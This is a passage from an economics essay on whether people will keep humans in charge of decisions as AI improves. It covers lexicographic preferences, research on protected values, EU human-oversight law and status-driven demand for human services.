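Trammell's most important argument is that new products keep raising the limit on how much satisfaction people can get from goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who notice that people can use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, while a song always takes the same time to sing. They predict that people will one day spend nearly all their income on songs. After a thousand years of growth, people still spend close to 100 percent of their income on other things, because they invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

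He gives a version of his formula in which the ceiling is a variable, N:

N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

With N fixed, unlimited machine goods could still add at most N · e^(−K/N) to utility, which is 0.07 if N is 10 and K is 50. A person with a bonus of 0.13 for human control would then refuse any offer of more machine goods, and her preference would look absolute. If inventors raise N to 100 while K stays at 50, unlimited machine goods could add 61, which is hundreds of times her bonus. She would now accept a large enough offer, even though her bonus for human control hasn't changed. If N keeps growing along with K, utility has no ceiling, and the unlimited entries in the curvature table disappear.

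The decline of Coca-Cola's original drink illustrates the same point. If 7Up had been the only other soda, people would have tired of it as its makers flooded the market, and spending would have shifted to Coke. But companies had no reason to make that much 7Up. They invented other drinks instead, and made far less of each than it would take for people to tire of it. Trammell argues that human workers won't even have Coca-Cola's advantage of a single owner who can limit supply.

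Inventors can create new human services too, but Trammell thinks machines have the advantage because human services can't go beyond what a human can do, and machines have no comparable limit.

A new use can reverse a long decline in the value of computing. The podcaster Patel noted in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, his interview with both economists, that the number of transistors had grown at least a trillionfold while spending on computing had fallen as a share of the economy. People were running out of valuable uses for computation almost as fast as it got cheaper, much as the Mongolian economists would have expected. But he also said that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent now than three years ago, even though better chips have come out since, because more capable models have made its output more valuable.

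### The dispute over the American record

In the United States, rising incomes and technological change have pushed labour's share of income in opposite directions for decades. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, used data on all household spending and found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services. On its own, this should have raised labour's share as the country got richer. The price of capital goods also fell relative to consumer goods, which could have helped labour. Labour's share fell anyway because technology kept increasing the range of work done by capital.

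Trammell sees this as a smaller version of the Mongolian story. Hubmer's model contains a fixed list of 362 goods, and capital's share rises within them. Trammell thinks each of the 362 is a changing collection of products, in which new and more capital-intensive varieties keep replacing old ones. Hubmer doesn't describe his findings this way, so they show that the effect of technology outweighed that of preferences but leave open whether new products were the reason.

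Imas grants that labour's total share may fall, but answers that he is asking where spending and jobs go once commodities are cheap. He says Hubmer supports him on that question, because the richer households do favour human work. He also interprets the decline of craftsmen over the past two centuries differently. Most families were so poor that they chose a cheap factory shirt over a tailored one, and that choice is little evidence of what they would want once shirts cost almost nothing. Today's billionaires buy handmade clothes and art and eat food that someone prepared for them by hand.

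In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell replied that his own question is the one that matters for labour's future share. The rich have probably bought more human services than the poor ever since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. Studying someone in medieval England with forty times the average income wouldn't predict the budget of an American earning $40,000 in 2026, because most of what the American buys didn't exist then. Using today's billionaires to predict how people will spend in a richer future has the same problem.

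I think this reply succeeds against the argument from billionaires, because comparing rich and poor people at one moment holds the range of products fixed. It is less decisive against Imas's wider category. Performers were always a tiny group, whereas the sectors he counts as relational employ nearly 50 million Americans. But people buy much of that work from humans because no machine can do it, so the size of those sectors doesn't show how many buyers would still want a human if a machine could do the work. History doesn't provide a clean test either, since, as Trammell told Patel, no product has yet lost human labour from its whole supply chain. Capital earns only about half the value of American computers and electronics once suppliers are included.

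Imas accepts that the argument depends on whether people value human involvement for its own sake, which nobody has measured well. In the same interview he said that the relational story works only if "a human is not a horse". People dropped horses as soon as something else did the job, because they cared only about getting there. He also agreed that labour's share goes to zero if new machine-made products arrive fast enough and nothing comparable happens on the human side. To measure how much people value human involvement, he would ask how much extra they would pay for a service in which a human does one task, such as a doctor delivering the diagnosis, and machines do the rest.

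### From services to decisions

A result about services doesn't automatically apply to decisions, because humans can receive most of the money while making few of the decisions, as the million clients' advisers did. In Trammell's example, labour's share approaches 100 percent while the quantity of human work stays the same. Income-elastic demand can keep human judges and advisers well paid long after they stop making most decisions.

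This preference also applies only to decisions that people notice. A concertgoer can see that the pianist is human, but she can't see who chose the hall's electricity supplier or approved the loan for its roof, and she probably doesn't care. Trammell doubts that many people have a strong preference for human work deep in the supply chain, and that is where firms make most of their decisions. Firms also don't value an extra dollar of profit less as they get richer. Higher incomes could preserve human control of a company only if its owners or customers cared who ran it and were willing to give up money to keep humans in charge.

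Among private buyers, only the rich would keep human control. Suppose three people have incomes of 1, 4 and 8, all with γ = 2 and the same bonus of 0.13. When the AI's result is a hundred times better, only the richest still has a human decide. The other two want human control just as much but can't afford it. Even an average income of 8 would not make human control widespread if a few people held most of the money.

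Public decisions can escape this problem. A country can tax the rich to give everyone a human judge, and a defendant doesn't shop for a judge, so she won't switch to new products one purchase at a time. New products can still increase what the country gives up by keeping human judges, for instance if an AI court would also settle disputes in a day. Trammell told Patel that society's reliance on human legislators, judges and jurors seems transitional to him, because people have reorganised their politics many times and much more efficient AI-run systems would probably out-compete the rest. His prediction is about competition between states, so it could come true even if every citizen's wish for a human judge grew stronger each year.

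## Giving human decisions absolute priority

Someone with a lexicographic preference for human control ranks options by how much human control they leave and considers money only to break ties, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words with the same first letter. This preference doesn't depend on extra money losing its value to the person who holds it. By contrast, a rich person may refuse every offer an AI can make because more money would barely benefit her, but only until inventors create something new that she wants to buy.

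Let h be the amount of human control and c what she can consume. She prefers option A to option B if

h(A) > h(B), or h(A) = h(B) and c(A) > c(B).

This rule does not depend on the advantage ratio R. If Ana applied it to her retirement plan, she would keep her human adviser whether the AI's plan paid 1.1 times as much or a million times as much. Her percentage premium is infinite, so she never switches to the AI. She still cares about money and would choose whichever of two human advisers offered the plan that paid more.

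The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no ordinary utility function can represent this preference when control comes in degrees. Suppose h, the share of cases that humans review, can be any number from 0 to 1, and some function U gives each combination of h and c a number that matches her ranking. At every level of h she prefers $2 to $1, so U gives $2 a higher number than $1, with a gap between them. The gaps for different levels of h can't overlap, because $1 with slightly more control ranks above $2 with slightly less. Every gap contains at least one fraction, such as 3/7, so each level of h would have a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so U can't exist.

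If control is all or nothing, this difficulty disappears. With h equal to 1 for a human decision and 0 for an AI decision, the function

U = h + c / (1 + c)

matches her ranking exactly, because c/(1+c) never reaches 1. This is the fixed bonus v again, set as large as everything money could ever add. A modeler who wants to include such people can therefore do so with familiar tools.

### Once basic needs are met

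Few people would keep a human adviser if it meant going hungry. A more plausible version puts control first only above some level of consumption, m, that covers basic needs. She then compares options by

1. consumption up to m,
2. human control,
3. consumption beyond m.

Suppose m is $30,000 a year. If the adviser's plan would leave Ana with $28,000 and the AI's with $29,000, she chooses the AI. If the adviser's plan would leave her with $30,000, she stays with him even if the AI's would leave her with $3 million.

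The idea that wants are ordered by urgency goes back to Georgescu-Roegen's *Choice, Expectations and Measurability* (1954), in which a less pressing want decides a choice only after the more pressing ones are met. Stahn (2006), in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen*, describes this as an attack on the Archimedean axiom, the assumption that enough of one good always makes up for losing another, but adds that Georgescu-Roegen did not complete it.

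Under the threshold version, a better AI has no effect on anyone whose needs a human can meet. The danger is that m could rise. If AI systems outbid people for land and energy, $30,000 may stop covering rent and heating. People may also come to see an AI-designed medicine as a basic need, and anyone who could get it only by delegating would then delegate.

The philosopher John Rawls gave political liberty a similar place in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His first principle, which gives everyone equal basic liberties, takes priority over his second, which concerns fair opportunity and the position of the worst off. *Lexical priority* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, explains that he wanted a systematic alternative to weighing values by intuition. Pomona College's *Rawls on Liberty* (2015) states the resulting rule: "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty." No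 gain in wealth can therefore justify restricting it. Rawls, too, set a threshold, applying the rule only where conditions were good enough for people to make real use of their liberties.

Rawls counts the rights to vote and hold office among the basic liberties, which he says can't be traded for wealth, so an AI government that abolished elections would break his rule however rich it made people. The rule gives much less support to a defendant who wants a human judge. If an AI court jailed fewer innocent people, a follower of Rawls could even argue that it protected liberty better.

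Rawls's readers disagree about whether he justified such a strict ranking. Taylor (2014) writes that the priority of liberty, if anything, became more important in Rawls's work as he grew less sure of his other strict priorities. According to *The Priority of Liberty*, a reply to Taylor, he also argues that Rawls's reasons support a high priority for liberty but not a lexical one without a further commitment. This difference hardly matters in most political disputes, because nobody offers a country a thousand times its income to give up its elections. It matters a great deal if the AI's advantage has no limit, because a high but finite priority then amounts to a large premium, which R eventually exceeds.

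### Four decisions

How reasonable strict priority seems depends on what the human decision is for.

Suppose 10,000 innocent people stand trial each year, and juries convict 200 of them where an AI would convict 20. Keeping juries therefore means 180 more wrongful convictions a year. A better AI could prevent at most 20 more, so a large finite premium on human decisions would be enough to protect juries. If juries convicted 5,000, only strict priority would protect them. American defendants also routinely give up a jury trial in return for a lighter sentence, though the state may not take the right away from them.

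An AI can't cast Ana's vote better than she can, because the purpose of the vote is to record her judgment. It might predict her choice and save her the trip to the polling station, so giving human voters strict priority takes only a few hours of each person's time, as long as elected humans govern about as well as an AI would. If countries run by AI grew much faster, a country that kept elections with real power could give up more income every year.

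Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Strict priority can mean that nobody launches without a human's consent, which still allows an AI to object. Suppose a commander would wrongly approve a launch on 1 false alarm in 100 and an AI on 1 in 1,000. If both have to agree and their mistakes are independent, 1 false alarm in 100,000 would lead to a launch. Requiring both to agree also slows the response to a real attack, and someone who relies on fast retaliation to deter an enemy may find that delay unacceptable.

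Suppose surgeons choose the right operation for 9,500 of 10,000 patients a year and the others die, while an AI would save 9,900. If the surgeon's judgment has strict priority, 400 more patients die each year, and most of them would presumably have chosen the AI. If the patient's consent has priority instead, she can ask the hospital to follow the AI, and a human still makes the decision that matters most to her.

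In the last two cases, requiring human consent costs much less than requiring humans to do all the judging. But a patient who always agrees to the AI's recommendations keeps only formal authority over her treatment.

### What strictness costs

When control comes in degrees, strict priority leads to choices that almost nobody would defend. A person who ranked hospitals this way would prefer one where humans reviewed 40.1 percent of cases to one where they reviewed 40 percent, even if only the second had a cure for cancer. If no benefit makes up for losing control, it is also hard to see how one could make up for a one-in-a-million chance of losing it, and nearly every action carries some such chance.

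Defenders can reply that the priority should cover only a sufficient level of control, such as humans always being able to stop a system and reverse what it did. Beyond that level, people could trade extra control for other things. This avoids the cancer example but doesn't fully solve the problem of risk. Someone still has to decide how small a chance of losing control is acceptable, and systems just above and just below that line would get completely different treatment. Speed limits and voting ages have the same defect, and most people accept it.

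Two absolute priorities can also conflict. If a hospital puts both human judgment and saving lives above everything else, it can't follow both in the surgical case. A lexicographic ranking of the two resolves the conflict, but then at most one of them is absolute. When two people disagree, no such ranking is available. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that if a government averages what people would pay for something and one person's answer is infinite, the average is infinite whatever everyone else wants. If people on opposite sides both answer this way, the method can't produce a decision.

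A person with one overriding aim need not neglect everything else. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which gives priority to preventing extreme suffering, argues that this aim requires many other things, from mathematics to political cooperation. Similarly, people who want to keep making decisions need schools, hospitals and a working economy. They may also need AI. A country that refused all AI in its defence might lose a war and, with it, its citizens' power to make any decisions, so even strict priority for human control could justify delegating some decisions to AI.

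### How firm refusals prove

Psychologists have studied absolute refusals of this kind, mostly about the environment and human life. They use the terms "protected values" and "sacred values" for things people refuse to trade. Their experiments didn't cover AI, so applying the results to human control relies on analogy.

Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that people treat values they refuse to trade off as rules about their own actions, not about results. This limits how far such values can preserve the share of decisions that humans make. Someone whose rule is "I will not let a machine judge my case" keeps a human judge for herself, but she need not object when others choose a machine and may do little to stop them.

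Baron and Leshner tested whether the refusals were as absolute as they sounded. They read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or removing dying patients' organs without consent. In 57 percent of answers, the students called the action unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would justify the action, they found one in about half of these cases, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals. In a later experiment, the share of refusals fell from 48 to 34 percent on the items participants had to reconsider and stayed the same on the others.

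Refusals weakened more when the harm became unlikely. In another experiment, 49 people acted as regulators who could approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species. Some participants said they would reject the wheat if it caused any harm, or even if it caused none. This is how often they and the other participants approved it when the benefit was certain.

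| Chance of harm | Approval where the person had called any harm unacceptable | Approval in the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7.5% | 33.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 50.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28.2% | 72.4% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43.0% | 85.5% |

A lexicographic preference combined with ordinary reasoning about risk would produce zeros in the middle column. In another experiment, people with protected values were about as sensitive to the size and probability of a harm as people without them. Baron and Leshner conclude that these values are "strong opinions, weakly held."

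On this evidence, people who refuse to let AI decide would make exceptions first where the stakes seem small or AI seems unlikely to change the outcome. Someone who would never accept an AI verdict might let an AI sort case files if she thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome of any given case. Baron and Leshner add that a policy turns a probability into a frequency. Over a hundred million files, that chance means about a hundred changed outcomes. People can therefore give up a lot of control through steps that each look harmless.

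How someone presents the trade also matters. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people react with moral outrage when someone puts a price on a sacred value. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), they often accept the same trade when someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. People might therefore be outraged by a minister who says that AI judges would save $400 million, but listen to one who says that they would keep 400 innocent people out of prison. If so, absolute refusals would hold up better against an AI that gets cheaper than against one that gets better at protecting lives and liberty. Most of the exceptions that Baron and Leshner's participants thought of fit this pattern, trading lives for more lives or species for more species.

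Moral rules also carry less weight when people compare options. Bartels (2008) found that such rules affected whether people approved of a harmful decision when they judged it alone, but that people went by total harm when they judged two choices side by side. Publishing error rates for human and AI courts would invite this kind of comparison, which could weaken a rule that always favors human decisions.

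However, in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people with strong protected values gave the same answers whether outcomes were described as gains or as losses, while other participants' answers changed. Their values also tended to create duties to act as well as prohibitions, so such people might campaign for human judges in general as well as insisting on one in their own cases. All of Baron and Leshner's questions were hypothetical, and they say their results can't predict behaviour. In their first experiment, nine tenths of the refusals held when challenged. If even one person in a hundred refused a real AI as firmly, the human share of decisions would have a floor, provided everyone else didn't keep adding more decisions.

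People can also have reason to follow an absolute rule without believing in an absolute value. Baron and Leshner recount a utilitarian argument that people who are bad at recognising justified exceptions do better by allowing none. Terrorists, for example, usually believe that their case is the exception. The argument applies well to delegation when people can't check an AI's claim to be better, since an unreliable or dishonest system could make the same claim. It is weaker when the evidence is good. A hospital with measured survival rates from a million operations has little reason to doubt that it can recognise a justified exception.

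### Reserving some decisions

Strict priority over a limited set of decisions avoids most of the objections, and it still secures something that a percentage premium can't. If people reserve D decisions a year for humans out of a total of N, the human share by number never falls below

D / N,

whatever happens to R.

The floor still falls if N grows, just as a committed minority's share falls when everyone else has more decisions made. Weighted by stakes, the human share could be far higher, because the decisions reserved for humans would presumably include verdicts, elections and the use of nuclear weapons.

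A fixed list of decisions reserved for humans would also cover a shrinking share of the kinds of decisions as new ones appear. If a legislature reserves 10 of 100 kinds and the number of kinds doubles every ten years, the list covers 5 percent of them after a decade and 2.5 percent after two. To stay at 10 percent, the legislature would have to notice new kinds in time and reserve one in ten of them. It could instead reserve every decision that fits a description, such as taking away someone's freedom, so that new kinds are included automatically. An official could still evade the rule by replacing a ruling with a "risk score" that the judge almost always follows.

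### Rules that require a human

If reserving decisions for humans is left to private choice, it covers only the people who care. Law can extend it to everyone, whatever they would pay. One example would be the minimum human presence in decisive coalitions that Moon and Boudreaux recommend. A tax on delegation would be milder, since it would raise the price of delegating without forbidding it. The European Union already has two kinds of rule, and neither is absolute.

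Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. It covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with her,
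- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards,
- she has explicitly consented.

In the contract and consent cases, she can still state her view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The GDPR doesn't cover police work and criminal prosecution, which a separate directive covers.

The word "solely" in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions leaves the most room for evasion, because a bank could ask a clerk to approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

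The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omitted the change.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. High-risk uses include some in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The article still allows an AI to make every decision in these areas if a person can step in.

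Article 14 comes closest to requiring a human decision in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are the areas where such systems matter most. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that one of the two people may be the system's operator and that recording their checks automatically in logs can be enough.

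None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets these dates.

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before those dates | only after a significant change in design |
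| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if unchanged |

How much human control the article preserves will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but an experiment is needed to find out whether people press it when the system is wrong.

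Words such as "proportionate" also invite regulators to weigh costs against benefits, which a lexicographic rule forbids. As AI gets better, a regulator could honestly conclude that less oversight is proportionate. But a legal rule can outlast the preferences behind it. Amending an EU regulation normally requires both the Parliament and the Council to agree, so either can keep a requirement for human decisions that the other would drop, even if no legislator gives human control absolute priority.

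## Human decision-makers as a source of status

One possible reason for wanting a human judge is that other people have to make do with a machine, and a law that guarantees everyone a human judge removes that reason. Economists call a good positional if people value having more of it, or a better version of it, than others have. Thorstein Veblen described this motive in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), arguing that rich households kept idle servants partly to show they could afford them. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that growth can't supply to everyone, such as a quiet house with a view or a job at the top of a profession.

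Human attention could become a positional good. A famous surgeon can't give the same hour to two patients, however rich the country gets.

People can get enough food or cars, but their desire for status is harder to satisfy. If everyone's consumption doubles, each person's position compared with others stays the same, and so does the wish to improve it. Someone at the top cannot rise further, but she has to keep spending to stay there if her rivals do. Imas expects spending to shift towards human services as people get richer, and gives this lasting desire for status as one reason the shift could continue for a long time.

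### A constant share of income

Suppose a person divides her income y between machine-made goods and human service. She buys an amount c of the first at price p and an amount h of the second at price w. H is the amount of human service that the average person buys, and her wellbeing is

(1 − θ) · ln c + θ · ln(h / H).

The weight θ measures how much she cares about having more human service than others. If she spends a fraction s of her income on humans, then c = (1 − s)y/p and h = sy/w, and her wellbeing becomes

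(1 − θ) · ln(1 − s) + θ · ln s + terms that don't contain s.

This is highest when s = θ. The AI's price appears only in terms that don't contain s, so it doesn't affect how she divides her money. If AI gets a thousand times cheaper, she buys a thousand times as many machine-made goods but spends the same fraction of her income on humans.

Now let θ be 5 percent for everybody. Output per person is 100, and each person can supply one unit of human service a year. Each person spends 5 on human service, so a unit costs 5. If AI raises output per person to 10,000, each person spends 500 on human service and still gets one unit, so the price rises to 500. The advantage ratio R has risen a hundredfold, and humans still receive 5 percent of all spending.

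The human share of decisions still falls, as it did for the million clients. If AI decisions grew in step with output, a human share that started at 5 percent of the number of decisions would drop to about 0.05 percent.

Patel puts wages at roughly 60 percent of the economy today, or 60 out of an output of 100. In the example, they would grow to 500 out of 10,000. If everyone worked in human services, average pay would rise about eightfold, but labour's share of income would fall from roughly 60 percent to 5 percent.

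Human service would also go to people in proportion to their incomes, because everyone spends the same fraction of their income on it. If the richest 1 percent received 90 percent of all income, they would get 90 percent of the human hours, and everyone else would share the rest.

### What comparison adds

The logarithm, not status, fixes the share at 5 percent. Each buyer takes H as given, so it doesn't affect her choice, and θ · ln h would have produced the same share. A person who simply enjoys human company, and whose enjoyment grows with the logarithm of how much she has, behaves exactly like one who wants to outdo her neighbours.

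Comparison matters when the direct enjoyment of human service runs out. This could happen if human service became more plentiful, for instance because AI did an adviser's paperwork and he could see ten times as many clients. Suppose a person's wellbeing is

ln c + 0.143 · (1 − e^(−h)),

where the number 0.143 makes her spend 5 percent of her income on humans when h is 1. Her neighbour has the same formula, except that h/H replaces h, so he cares only about how his human service compares with the average. This is the share of income that goes to humans if everyone is like her, and if everyone is like him.

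| Human service per person (h) | If people enjoy it directly | If people compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 5% |

After ten human consultations in a year, another is worth almost nothing to someone who values only the consultation itself. It is still worth something to someone who wants status, because when everyone has ten, an eleventh would put him 10% above the average, just as an extra tenth of a consultation did when everyone had one.

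His spending achieves very little for society. If everyone buys the same amount, h/H is 1 for each of them and nobody is ahead. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. The money isn't entirely wasted, because it goes to human workers, but they could have spent those hours on something else.

### Evidence that exclusion raises value

The experiments on this motive sold T-shirts and art prints. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, proposed that a person enjoys owning something more when somebody else wants it even more and can't have it. In their model,

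value to the owner = own taste + α · (strongest taste among those excluded − own taste),

and the second part is zero if none of the excluded people wants the good more than she does. The number α measures how much she enjoys other people's unmet desire.

They tested this in four experiments, in which people bid for a good that they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

| Good and setting | Participants | Effect of excluding others |
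|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, laboratory, enough for everyone | 118 | Median offer of $5.00 instead of $2.50 |
| T-shirt, laboratory, auction of a single shirt | 274 | Average bid 78 cents higher |
| Art print, online, one to three others at risk of exclusion | 446 | Offers 68 cents higher with three at risk than with one, if the others wanted it at least as much |
| Art print, online, 40 of 100 people excluded | 100 | Median offer of $6 instead of $4 |

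In the first experiment, groups of four, six or eight people sat at numbered desks, and the experimenter rolled a die to pick who could not buy a shirt. The others wrote down the most they would pay for one, under the same random-price rule as in the games experiment. There were enough shirts for all of them, and the die roll gave no information about the shirts' quality.

The auction is a stricter test because excluding bidders reduces competition, which should lower the others' bids. The remaining bidders bid more anyway. Excluding two people from a group of six raised bids about twice as much as adding two people to a group of four. When the experimenters excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, bids stayed close to their normal level.

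The third experiment, with the art print, directly tested whether the effect of exclusion depends on how much other people want the item. Some participants learned that the people who might be excluded wanted the print at least as much as they did, and others learned that those people wanted it no more than they did. Exclusion raised offers only in the first group, where the average offer rose from $3.67 to $4.35. About half of that group offered more as exclusion increased, and a fifth offered less.

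In summarizing these results, Imas says willingness to pay roughly doubled. That is true of the median in the first experiment, but the paper describes the rise there as nearly 50 percent. The increase was under 20 percent in the third experiment, and the median rose by 50 percent in the last. The effect seems real, since it appeared in the laboratory and online and with two different goods, but its size depends a lot on the setting.

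These results also don't establish the logarithm that the constant share requires. In Imas and Madarász's model, the pleasure of exclusion is limited by how much somebody else wants the good. If the keenest person excluded would pay $250 for a human adviser, that limits how much exclusion can add to the value Ana places on hers. The amount would grow as fast as her income only if other people's willingness to pay did too. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with people of very different incomes, or with the same people after they become much richer.

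### Exclusivity and AI

A T-shirt involves no human decision and hardly any visible human labour, so the experiments show that people pay for exclusivity in general. Whether this helps human workers depends on whether human work is more exclusive than AI work. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this by having people bid real money for physical art prints. According to the interview with Patel, each participant saw a print made by either a person or AI, and learned either that it was the only copy or that there would be 500.

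Imas reports that people valued the human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, and the AI-made print 21 percent more. He thinks people see anything an AI makes as reproducible, even when told that only one copy exists. In the interview he said the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print, which doesn't match the 21 percent figure. Neither account includes a margin of error.

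If exclusivity raises the price of the human print by 44 percent and the AI print by 21 percent, it raises the price of human work relative to AI work by a factor of 1.44/1.21, or 1.19. A fixed premium of that size would delay a switch to AI by about three months if AI's relative cost halved every year. If exclusivity had no effect on the AI print, the factor would be 1.44 and the delay about six months. Exclusivity could preserve a human share for longer only if the gap between human and AI work widened as AI got cheaper or people got richer. The experiment compared them only once, so it did not test whether the gap widens.

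In the interview, Imas says the human print lost value when there were 500 copies because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist, which isn't really about status. Research on art labelled as human-made or AI-made offers similar explanations. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people rated the same work lower when they believed a machine had made it. It attributes this to the effort behind human work, its authentic connection to a maker, and the experience and agency that people see in a human mind. Someone who values these things doesn't need others to go without them, and may get enough of them, whereas the desire for status is hard to satisfy.

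In one exercise described by Columbia Business School, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 percent less than art labelled as human-made. But the human label raised a work's value only when people saw it next to work labelled as AI-made. This suggests that people were comparing the works with each other, which they could do without wanting to own more than their neighbours.

There is little sign that people will pay more for human work when copies are unlimited. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to more than 650 people. They told half of them that an AI had written it and let the other half believe it was Brown's. Porter (2025) reports in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* that they concluded many people who say they value human work seem unwilling to pay for it. The games experiment also found no clear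 premium. A status motive would explain both results, since nobody had an exclusive claim on the story or the games, but so would the simpler explanation that most people don't care much who made them.

### Mechanical watches after quartz

The nearest historical parallel is probably the mechanical watch. Quartz watches, which reached the market in 1969, keep better time than mechanical ones and soon became far cheaper. Employment in the Swiss watch industry fell from about 90,000 around 1970 to a little over 30,000 by the mid-1980s. Mechanical watches then recovered as luxury goods, bought by people who could have had a more accurate watch for much less.

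Mechanical watches made up roughly a third of Swiss watch exports by number and four fifths by value in the late 2010s. The average exported mechanical watch therefore sold for about eight times as much as the average quartz one. Switzerland makes only a small part of the world's watches, and most of the others are quartz, so the mechanical share worldwide is much lower by number.

The watches show that a technically inferior product can keep most of the spending in a market for decades after a cheaper and better one arrives. But the industry recovered only after losing about two thirds of its jobs, and a country that lost that share of its judges or doctors might find it much harder to train new ones.

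The parallel with mechanical watches is weaker on the two points that matter most here. Machines do much of the work of making a modern mechanical watch, so buyers are paying only partly for human labour, and also for the brand and the mechanism. The owner also wears the watch without relying on it for the time, since she has a phone. People could similarly pay a good deal to have a human adviser while an AI makes the decisions.

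### Other things to compete over

Status seekers can compete over almost anything scarce. Imas and Madarász discuss a study by Bursztyn and colleagues (2018) of a credit card with an income requirement. When the requirement was lower, existing customers became more interested in a more expensive and exclusive card. The benefit came from having a plastic card that other people couldn't get. Sellers can also make machine-made goods scarce on purpose, as Google did when it gave out early Gmail accounts by invitation.

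In Forethought's essay, Trammell expects the rich to bid up the prices of whatever is in limited supply, including land, historical artefacts and human labour. He also argues that status could eventually work against labour. People already buy sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and famous hotels partly for the prestige, and accept a lower return than they could earn elsewhere. Trammell places these purchases on a scale from useless monuments to productive investments. At the productive end, people compete over who is richest, and they win by spending as little as possible on servants and as much as possible on capital.

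Suppose two equally rich people each earn 10 percent a year on their fortunes. One spends half of that on a human staff, and the other reinvests all of it to climb the wealth ranking. After 50 years the investor owns about 91 percent of their combined wealth and spends none of it on human service. Trammell points out that two people competing for wealth rank in this way could be enough to drive capital's share of income towards 100 percent, once machines can build machines without human help.

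This argument works only if people find wealth rankings at least as satisfying as other kinds of status. Some of the very rich seem to compete in this way, but people also admire those who spend money well, and an unspent fortune may be less impressive than a private orchestra. There is no good evidence on which kind of status people will prefer when capital is abundant. Trammell's conclusion doesn't depend on most people preferring rankings, though. If a few do, and the returns to capital stay high, their fortunes will outgrow everyone else's.

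Rivalry can also raise demand for AI. Trammell calls goods "contest goods" if their value depends on having more of them than an opponent, as with weapons, cybersecurity, lawyers and advertising. If AI provides these goods, they compete with human service for the same income, and comparison with others protects their share of spending just as it protected the human share in the table.

Suppose people spend 5 on human service, 5 on a contest good and 90 on everything else, and the supply of the contest good then grows a hundredfold while the supply of the other two stays the same. Whether the share of spending on human service rises or falls depends on how quickly the value of an extra unit of the contest good falls as its supply grows.

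- If its price falls a hundredfold, spending on it stays at 5, and humans keep 5 percent. Trammell considers this a natural central case.
- If its price falls faster, for example because extra lawyers stop changing the verdict once both sides have plenty, spending on it shrinks and the human share rises slightly.
- If its price doesn't fall at all, spending on it rises to 500, and the human share drops to 0.8 percent. This could happen in a war in which the larger force is almost certain to win, so that each side always wants more.

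The last possibility is the most worrying for human control, because a government in such a race would also face pressure to hand its military decisions to AI.

### Who would receive the money

Even if human services keep a stable share of spending, that money might go to very few people. If customers want human service for its prestige, they will want the best-known humans. Trammell mentions a future in which labour keeps a noticeable share of income only because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's wages shrink indefinitely as a share of the economy.

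In the example with θ at 5 percent, people spent 500 each on human service after output had risen a hundredfold. If the most famous 1 percent of workers received 90 percent of that spending, the rest would earn about 50 each, compared with 60 today. Typical workers would then be worse off than they are now, unless they also owned some capital or received some through taxes.

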